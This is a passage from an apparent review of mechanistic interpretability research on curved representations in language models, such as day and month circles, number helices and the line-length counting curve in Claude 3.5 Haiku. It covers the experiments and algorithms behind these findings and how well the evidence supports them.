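Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the hidden states for two examples, and the sums run over all pairs. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better, and a map that sent every hidden state to the same point would score 0. They compared seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles, logarithmic lines and sets of equidistant clusters, on models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they shuffled the labels, which destroys any relation between a hidden state and its date, and fitted the best-scoring shape again.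 The table shows the scores for two of the models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

| Concept | Best shape | Llama | Llama, shuffled | Qwen | Qwen, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date in the year | Circle | 1.93 | 1.00 | 2.93 | 0.86 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 5.51 | 1.00 | 8.16 | 0.96 |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle | 1.97 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Length of an activity | Logarithmic line | 3.00 | 0.51 | 2.60 | 0.52 |
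| How often an event recurs | Logarithmic line | 3.41 | 0.52 | 3.65 | 0.50 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

The date circle scores well above its control in both models. The 24-hour circle does not, so the evidence for it is weak, even though a circle was the best of the seven candidates. The logarithmic lines suggest that the step from days to weeks is about as large as the step from months to years, but the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly that way, and Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused the pattern.

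Even for dates, the evidence that the loop closes is weaker than the shuffled control suggests. The control shows that the hidden states carry some information about the date, but they would also do so if the dates lay on an open curve. Testing whether the loop closes requires comparing the circle with other shapes. Across 500 resamples of the Llama data, the circle averaged 2.27, the semicircle 2.15 and the straight line 1.85. The circle's lead is statistically reliable but small.

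The result for historical events helps to interpret one of the three GPT-2 loops, the one for years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues described it as a circle, but 1999 is not next to 1900 as December is next to January. Tiblias and colleagues describe the same shape as a U, and in their tests a semicircle best fit event years in all five instruction-tuned models.

The top-ranked shape also depended on the question. With the same three dates in the prompt, the hidden states at its end formed a circle when the question was who acted first, and separate clusters when it was who acted in a particular season. The method can rank only the shapes that a researcher supplies, so a model might use a shape that nobody tested.

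### Learning the curve from the data

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removed the need to name a shape. An ordinary linear probe needs a fixed target, such as the release year of a film, but Modell's Manifold Probe chooses the target too. It searches for the smooth function of the year that a linear probe can predict best, then for the best one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It writes the curve as

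φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

where z is the year, each f is one of these functions, and each u is the vector that the model uses to encode it. If z were a position on a circle, the first two functions could be its cosine and sine. If a model stored years along a straight line, only the year itself would be readable, and a probe for any further function would fail on new examples.

Modell applied the method to layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, half of them held out for testing. The most readable function was almost exactly the release year, which agrees with earlier work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who read release years with a linear probe. Other functions were also readable, so the representation is curved. After a rotation that made five of them easier to interpret, they roughly picked out individual decades, and linear probes explained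 between 34% and 44% of their variance on the held-out works. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the 32 functions Modell examined were concentrated on single states. The model apparently folds the two-dimensional map of the country through many more dimensions, which would make it easier for a later layer to select one state.

Adding vectors from the learned time curve to the hidden state at a title's last token also shifted the release years the model predicted. The effect was strongest around layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20. The method needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, unless the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions.

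### Spheres

Places on Earth are a natural test for a surface that closes on itself. Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts that say where three people live and ask who lives closest to one of them. They fitted the hidden states at that person's city to four geometries. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere scored 2.29, distances along the Earth's surface 2.12, a cylinder 2.07 and a flat map 1.93. The sphere also came first and the flat map last in the two other models. The margins are again modest, but the agreement across three model families is reassuring.

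In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) studied a more demanding case, the night sky. They gave seven open models 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", replacing X with 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They took the hidden state at the last token, reduced it to its top eight principal components, and fitted a linear map to the object's true position on a unit sphere. They tested the map by leaving one object out and predicting its position from a fit to the others.

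In six of the models, the map explained up to 65–85% of the variance at the best layers, with a median error as low as 12–21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10–15 degrees, so the predicted positions are usually in roughly the right part of the sky. The sphere was clearest at layer 66 of 88 in Mistral Large 2, where it took up most of the top four components and the remaining direction separated stars from constellations.

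Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested whether another kind of map could be mistaken for a sphere. Astronomers list positions by declination and right ascension, the sky's equivalents of latitude and longitude. On a flat chart with these coordinates, two objects on either side of the line where right ascension jumps from 360 degrees to 0 would be far apart. In a regression on the distances between hidden states, however, right ascension contributed nothing. A three-dimensional map of space also failed to fit, because the radius of a star's representation was not consistently related to its distance from Earth.

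Berdnikov and Liokumovich call this the first curved, irreducible feature manifold of more than one dimension in a language model. The sphere of cities is arguably an earlier example, although the sky study rules out more alternatives. The sky sphere depends heavily on the prompts. With general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the signal in the top eight components fell almost to zero. The last token of "the closest constellation to X is" is also where the model predicts the answer, so the sphere may partly reflect which names the model is about to produce. Berdnikov and Liokumovich do not settle how the directions of the sphere relate to the output vectors.

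### Curves of inferred distributions

Some shapes represent what the model has inferred from the text rather than a concept the text names. The idea comes from 2024 work on belief states by Shai and colleagues. Suppose a hidden process with three internal states produces a sequence of symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities sum to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such sequences would represent these probabilities with a fractal pattern, and then found it. Engels and colleagues regard this as a clear case of a feature that needs several dimensions, but in a toy setting. They looked for something similar in their own GPT-2 groups by colouring them by the next token, and found some sign of it in a group for the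 word "such" and one for the letter B.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number were close to the true distribution. The researchers then varied the distribution and collected the hidden states at the commas, where the model predicts the next number.

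At layer 14, the hidden states for means from 300 to 700 lay along one smooth curve, and those for standard deviations from 20 to 200 lay along another at right angles to it. Probes distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. A probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. The same direction should work everywhere on a straight line, so this drop in accuracy is evidence of curvature that does not depend on a plot. When the mean of the numbers jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean followed quickly, while the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle.

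Sarfati and colleagues also tried to steer the last layer from a mean of 300 to 500. Moving the hidden states in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 produced a mean of 500, but with a spread well above the correct 100. Moving them along the curve kept the output much closer to the intended distribution.

### Arches and loops that PCA produces by default

Many of these shapes first appeared in PCA plots, and statisticians have known for decades that such plots are full of arches. PCA only projects, so it cannot bend a straight line. But an arch requires very little of the data. Suppose that items have an order, that neighbours are similar, and that items far apart are all about equally different. If t is an item's place in the order, running from 0 to 1, the first two components follow roughly cos πt and cos 2πt. Because

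cos 2πt = 2 cos² πt − 1

the points trace out a parabola. If the first and last items are also neighbours, the components follow cos 2πt and sin 2πt instead, and the points form a circle.

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) explains why votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives produced such an arch, known as a horseshoe. Horseshoes generally arise when items have a hidden ordering and the distances between them are informative only for nearby items. According to the paper, there are hundreds of examples in real applications.

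Neuroscientists have met a related problem. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case where every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i carries it with strength aᵢ and a small random time shift τᵢ. Its activity is then approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

so PCA finds a second component that follows the slope of the signal, even though there is only one signal. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* shows that simulated neurons with random delays also form a horseshoe in the plane of the first two components. When that study looked for rotations in real recordings, it compared them with permuted data that had the same covariance, which is a much stricter control than plain shuffling. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary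 on a paper by Shinn about misleading PCA patterns, warn more generally that the most intuitive reading of such a plot may be wrong.

Many concepts in hidden states have an order and similar neighbours, even though hidden states have no recording delays. Almost any smooth representation of years, temperatures or means should therefore form an open arch. The hidden states do lie on a curve, but we can learn little about the model from its particular form. Modell's functions have a similar problem, since smooth functions that are uncorrelated with each other have to look like waves. Testing them on held-out works at least shows that the hidden states carry the information.

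The day and month circles are harder to explain away, because Sunday sits next to Monday and December next to January. If the days were all equally different, a plot would still show them in some order around its centre, but that order would match the week only once in 360 times. For months, the figure is about once in 20 million. Chance can't plausibly account for both circles, let alone for their recurrence in a second model. The circles may still reflect only that neighbouring days and months occur in similar text.

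### Shapes that a model may not use

A model can represent days or months in a clear circle and still be unable to do arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" for all 49 combinations of seven days and seven durations. It completed 8 correctly, when guessing a day at random would get about 7. On the equivalent task for months, it got 10 out of 144, against 12 for guessing.

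The same thing happened with dates. Of the two models in the table, Qwen had a much neater circle, but Tiblias and colleagues found that it named the right person only 36% of the time, barely better than picking one of the three names at random. Llama, with the rougher circle, was right 81% of the time. Across tasks, neater shapes went with higher accuracy only among the Llama models, which performed above chance.

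Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the models that can reason at length for the coordinates of objects in the night sky. Most answers were within one degree for stars, galaxies and other objects apart from constellations. The sphere in the hidden states is too coarse to be the source of these answers. A model can apparently produce them without it, since gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was just as accurate despite being the only one of the seven models without a clear sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the sphere, and they list its role as an open question.

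Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, at the last token of each date. Noise in the two dimensions their method had identified lowered the model's accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model relies on those two dimensions, but not that it relies on the circle, because noise destroys information about the date however the model arranges it.

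## Reverse engineering: arithmetic by rotation and counting on curves

To show that a model computes with a circle, researchers have to trace how the values on it pass from the input through particular attention heads and MLPs to the output. They first did this in small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a maximum. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Weekdays follow the same arithmetic. If Monday is 0, four days after Saturday (5) is Wednesday (2).

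### The clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, credit *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) with the discovery that one-layer transformers generalise on modular addition when they learn to arrange the numbers in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out the complete algorithm used by a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. The network quickly memorised its training data, 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but answered unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through that data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

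The algorithm is easier to follow modulo 7, with the positions in the weekday table. To compute 5 + 4, the network does three things:

1. It places 5 at (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 at (−0.901, −0.434).
2. Its attention and MLP multiply these coordinates and combine the products. The first coordinate of the answer is (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.22. The second is (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.98. This is the position of 2.
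3. It takes the dot product of this point with the position of every possible answer. The score is 1 for 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, and negative for the rest.

The second step adds the two angles, using the formulas for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b). *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the clock algorithm, because turning the hand of a clock adds hours in the same way.

A single circle is impractical for 113 numbers, because an answer that is off by one would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer. The network instead used five circles, on which the numbers from 0 to 112 go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. The score of a candidate answer c is then roughly

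Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over those five values of k. The correct answer gets the maximum on every circle, while an answer that is off by one averages −0.39 across the five.

Nanda and colleagues found this formula in the weights as well as in the outputs. The matrix that converts MLP neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Along each direction, the MLP's output closely followed the predicted function of a + b. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

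### The pizza algorithm

The same circle can support a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and held the attention constant in some of them, so that attention could no longer multiply the two inputs. These networks still learned circles, but they worked with the midpoint between the two numbers. (The toy networks in *Towards Understanding Grokking* had also computed their answers from the sum of two learned vectors.) If n numbers lie once around a circle, the midpoint of a and b is

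cos(π(a − b)/n) · (cos(π(a + b)/n), sin(π(a + b)/n))

Modulo 7, the pairs 1 + 1, 4 + 5, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all sum to 2. Their midpoints lie at different distances from the centre (1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22), and some lie on opposite sides of it, but all four are on the same line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on to find the answer. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, hence the name.

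The network has to treat the two opposite slices alike, which it can do by doubling the midpoint's angle. Two points on opposite sides differ by 180 degrees, so after doubling they differ by a full turn and coincide. An MLP can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for candidate c is

|cos(π(a − b)/n)| · cos(2π(a + b − c)/n)

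The first factor is new, and it weakens the answer when a and b are far apart on the circle. The second is the clock's score. Modulo 12, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, even though their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by combining several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, it answered 32.8% of problems correctly. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles reached 100%.

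The two networks would be hard to tell apart from a PCA plot because both show the same kind of circle. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by their scores. When the pizza network was reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

Small changes in a network's settings or its random starting weights can determine which algorithm it learns. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention between constant and fully learned, and found that networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as the learned part increased. Wider networks needed a larger learned part to switch. Many networks learned neither algorithm, even though the task is circular by definition. Of the one-layer transformers that answered every held-out problem correctly, only 34% had circular embeddings by the paper's strict criterion, and among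 networks with two to four layers only 6% to 12% did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

Later papers argue that the clock and the pizza have much in common. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a pair of numbers as a point on a torus, a surface with one angle for each number, and modular addition as a map from the torus to a circle. It proposes that different networks compute this map through different intermediate steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds groups of neurons in both types of network that narrow the answer down to roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as every fourth number. Combining the groups singles out one answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders.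 Both descriptions seem right at their own level of detail, but the intermediate steps still matter for predicting mistakes, because only the pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model also needs to represent how large a number is. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three general-purpose models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. In GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer, one component increased steadily with the number, while others repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns into one formula for the hidden state at the number a:

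h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, gives each of the nine functions in the brackets its own direction. With one period, the shape would be an ordinary helix, a circle stretched along a line. Here four circles share the same line. The number 37 is seven tenths of the way around the period-10 circle, two fifths of the way around the period-5 circle, and halfway around the period-2 circle. These positions encode its last digit and whether it is odd. The period-100 circle and the line show roughly how large the number is.

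The choice of periods is less certain than the formula makes it look. The signal at period 2 appeared when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 359 and vanished when they also included 360. They included period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The stronger evidence comes from activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem such as 12 + 45, replaced the hidden state at 12 with the point the formula gives for 37, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 82 increased. The table gives the average increase at the layer where it was largest, as a percentage of the increase from patching in the real hidden state. "PCA" means keeping only the real state's top nine principal components, and "Polynomial" means a formula with powers of *a* instead of circles. The real state had little effect on *a* modulo 2, so small differences look large there.

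| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the full hidden state, and most of that came from the circles. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But on three of the other tasks, the nine principal components did better than the helix, so the hidden states must contain something about numbers that the formula doesn't capture.

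Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds a and b across its 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b at that token, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The activations of the most influential neurons vary periodically with a, b and a + b, with the same four periods as the helix.

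Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the MLPs turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They call the algorithm a clock, but a pizza-like method could also start from circles for a and b and end with a circle for a + b. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the output, and they suspect that Llama uses additional algorithms.

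Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line in GPT-J's hidden states that fits the numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 (where 1 is a perfect fit). Adding positions along this line would be a simpler method, but it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums under 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors in position are enough to shift a sum to a neighbouring number. Circles with short periods spread neighbouring numbers much further apart, as decimal digits do.

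### Four tests for the same shape

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested such shapes much more broadly in the same three models. They examined 108 concepts in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and intermediate products. For each concept, they asked whether a probe can read it, what shape its values form, whether the shape belongs to that concept or to a related one, and whether the answer depends on it. They read and changed the hidden states only at the final "=" sign.

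Probes could read the concept in 89% of cases. To identify the shape, Kumar and colleagues compared six candidates with a smooth curve that has no repeating part. The best fit was a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value, in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons, and a torus with two periods in 230. The plain helix fit best only twice. This refines the earlier account, because the ribbon includes the helix as a special case. The comparison penalises unnecessary flexibility, but many comparisons use thousands of problems, so even a slight change in radius could be enough to favour the ribbon.

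Kumar and colleagues' third test checked whether a concept's shape was its own or inherited from related concepts. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle of final digits could be a by-product of how the model represents 21. They removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. If a shape's advantage in fit over the smooth curve grew, they counted the shape as the concept's own, and otherwise as inherited. They counted 81% of 1,330 shapes as inherited, including every one for the final digit of a product.

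That figure depends heavily on the definition. The final digit follows entirely from the intermediate product, so Kumar and colleagues expected it to count as inherited. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others did (42% compared with 41%). The figure is a good reason not to name a shape after the concept a researcher happened to probe, but it doesn't show that most of these shapes are unused.

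For the fourth test, Kumar and colleagues replaced part of the hidden state with its average. Replacing everything the probe used lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Replacing only the directions that the shape occupies, at most five of them, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. In Llama's additions, this second drop was only 2.0 points, which fits the earlier suspicion that Llama also relies on other methods. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. As with the noise experiment on dates, even those cases show only that the model relies on these directions, not that it relies on the curve. The study looked only at the final token, so it did not test the helices at the two input numbers.

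### Counting characters to the end of a line

The most complete account of a curve in a large model comes from research on line breaking. Much of the text that models train on, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width, so a model has to predict where each line will break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line.

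The model first has to count the characters in the line, but it isn't given the length of each token. Several attention heads in the first layer produce rough estimates. At the start of a line, each of these heads attends to the previous line break, and after a few tokens it shifts to recent words. How far it has shifted indicates how many tokens the line contains so far. The head in effect multiplies that number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects the result if recent tokens were long or short. Different heads shift at different points. Each head's output lies almost along a single direction, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve, which heads in the second layer sharpen.

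Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Although the curve is not straight, a linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

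A second curve, at the line-break tokens, represents the width of the previous line. The model compares this width with the current character count using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head applies one learned matrix to the current hidden state and another to earlier ones, and attends most where the results have a large dot product. In a boundary head, these matrices twist the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the line's width. As in the weekday rotation, a single linear map moves every point along the curve by about the same amount.

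The first boundary head studied gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so it can't tell these distances apart alone. Other heads twist the curves by different amounts, and the heads' combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The model should break the line when the word is longer than the number of characters left, and a flat boundary in the combined space separates those cases from the rest. On real text, a boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average hidden states ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time. They did not work out how the model handles words of several tokens, or how it infers the line width from several earlier lines.

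### Why the curve ripples

The model stores 150 counts along a curve, a compromise between a straight line and a separate perpendicular direction for each count. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest counts would need enormous vectors. Separate directions would solve this but take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve's form with a simplified version in which the counts form a closed loop.

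Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all others. Any such pattern of similarities is a sum of cosine waves, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves. A plain circle keeps one wave and needs two dimensions. Adding a constant and a second wave takes five dimensions. If all five have equal weight, two points separated by an angle θ have a similarity of

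(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

| Separation | Circle, 2 dimensions | Two waves, 5 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.20 |

In five dimensions, similarity falls faster over short distances along the curve, so close neighbours are easier to distinguish. But it then becomes negative and rises again, which makes points on opposite sides slightly similar. The curve that produces this pattern bends back and forth as it goes round, and these bends are the ripples. With fewer dimensions, the peak has to be broader and more of the counts overlap.

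Gurnee and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the similarities between Haiku's count vectors. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled loop. This shows that ripples can store many ordered values efficiently, but not that they arose for that reason, since the statistics of text can also produce them. Efficiency also doesn't explain the twist, because a linear map can't slide a generic rippled curve along itself. It can do so if the curve is made of sines and cosines, and such a curve fits Haiku's counts almost as well as PCA does.

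### The same curve as ten features

Before finding the curve, Gurnee and colleagues tried probes and patching, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They got further with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Ten of its features respond to the character count, each over its own range. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two or three are active together, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them.

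These ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's vector. One can therefore describe a boundary head either as twisting a curve or as a list of interactions between count features and width features. Both descriptions are accurate, but the list is much longer, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort a "complexity tax". The geometric description is shorter only because the team already knew which number to place along the curve. Dictionaries of different sizes produced similar features here, so this curve is an easier case than the diluted ones that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

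### Mistakes that a mechanism explains

A known mechanism can explain a model's mistakes, as it does for the pizza network and opposite numbers. When GPT-J gets an addition problem wrong, its answer is ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. The helix may explain these errors, because numbers ten apart, such as 72 and 82, have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and only the long circle and the line separate them. The model's final scores also peak every ten numbers, which makes an answer that is off by ten the most likely alternative. A failure to carry is a less likely cause, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

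Gurnee and colleagues used their understanding of the line-breaking mechanism to cause a mistake on purpose. They noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. A plot of the count curve would not have revealed this. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, drew those heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones mostly resembled code or separators, and many also distracted the counting heads.

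### From one task or model to another

Small networks are most useful for showing what to look for, though even in them the right order of the values may not be obvious. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use a mixture of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had analysed the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, successive powers of 3 give 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. In that order, multiplying two numbers means adding their positions, counting from 0. For example, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, so their product is the number at position 5, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. In this order, the network's embeddings need only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding angles.

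Gurnee and colleagues also found similar rippled curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of tables, but did not trace how the model uses them. GPT-J's number helix jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers may follow a different pattern. Models such as Gemma 2 9B, which split numbers into separate digits, need extra steps to combine them. Llama does not seem to add plain numbers by rotation alone, so results from the small networks are not enough to show whether it adds days and months that way.

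## Intervention: whether models calculate with the day and month circles

To add two days to Monday, a model using the clock algorithm would rotate Monday's point on the weekday circle by two sevenths of a full turn to reach Wednesday. Two teams changed hidden states during calculations to test whether language models do this. The first found that the circle at the day's own token controls which day the model counts from. The second located the addition in a Llama model and found that it happens on other circles, which suit decimal numbers rather than the week or the year.

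### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues used the prompts "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They combined every day with every duration from one to seven days, and every month with every duration from one to twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day higher than the other six, or the right month higher than the other eleven.

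| Model | Weekdays | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |

GPT-2 does no better than chance on these prompts, so the team intervened on the other two models. Neither could solve the same kind of problem when it was written in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

Mistral's wrong answers were usually one step short (13 of 18 for weekdays and 17 of 19 for months). It could be rotating slightly too little around the circle, or counting the starting day as day one. It also got all seven prompts with a duration of seven days wrong, even though a full turn ends on the starting day. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday, regardless of the starting day, which doesn't look like a slightly inaccurate rotation.

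To find the circle, the team reduced the hidden states at the day token to their top five principal components and fitted a circular probe, a linear map from those components to the ideal positions of the days. They then replaced the hidden state with

h′ = h̄ + B(c′ − c̄)

where h̄ is the average hidden state at that token over all the prompts, c̄ is the position of this average in the circle's plane, c′ is the new day's point on the ideal circle, and B converts positions in the plane back into hidden states. Nothing in this formula comes from a run on the new day, only its label. Everything outside the plane becomes an average, because other parts of the hidden state may also identify the original day and later layers could fall back on them.

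The team replaced every day with each of the other six and every month with each of the other eleven, which gave 294 tests per layer for days and 1,584 for months. They measured how far the original answer's score fell relative to the score of the answer for the new day or month. For comparison, they replaced the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the new day or month, replaced only its top five principal components, or replaced it with the average.

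In the early layers of both models, changing the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire hidden state, and it usually worked better than replacing the five components. The plane lies within those five dimensions, so it can't hold more information about the day than they do. The circle intervention probably worked better because it averaged out the rest of the hidden state, which the five-component test left unchanged.

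In this experiment, two coordinates computed from an ideal circle were enough to make the model count from a day the researchers chose. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the circle than the experiments that added noise to a plane or averaged it out, which could only show that a model relies on certain directions.

Engels and colleagues also moved the point to places where no day lies. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre, out to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the top-scoring answer. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. But a model that merely recognised seven labels could produce the same pattern, because the regions closest to seven evenly spaced points are also wedges that meet at the centre.

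Because the fitted circle came from the same prompts as the test, the team repeated the experiment with the weekday plane they had found by clustering the vectors of Mistral's sparse autoencoder. They had trained that autoencoder on general text and instructions. At layer 8, the original answer's score minus the new answer's score averaged −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the fitted one, so the fitted plane worked only slightly better. When the team applied the layer 8 planes to layer 6, the fitted one stopped working (0.029), while the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. The model therefore uses the circle found by clustering, and that circle's plane works better across layers than the one fitted to the task.

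### Where the answer appears

The replacement changes the starting day before the model adds anything, so it can't show how the addition works. Engels and colleagues traced the later steps with ordinary activation patching. MLPs process the day and the duration at their own tokens, then a few attention heads copy the results to the last token, where more MLPs produce the answer. The heads copy the day in layers 15 to 17, which is why changing it at its own token stops affecting the answer around those layers.

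The answer did not form a visible circle in the top principal components at the last token. To look for a less prominent circle, the team took Mistral's hidden states at layer 25 and subtracted everything that a linear regression could predict from the day and the duration separately. The remainder formed a clear circle, with the seven answers in order. The team took this as a hint that the late MLPs use something like the clock or pizza algorithm.

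Finding the answer on a circle is only weak evidence that the model calculated with the circle, because a model that reached the answer in some other way could still place it there before choosing a word. Distinguishing these possibilities requires intervening at the point where the model combines the day with the duration.

### August plus six

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of Llama 3 8B. They asked the model questions such as what month is six months after August, and similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. They also gave it sums such as "6+8=". Durations went up to two full cycles, which is 24 months for the month questions.

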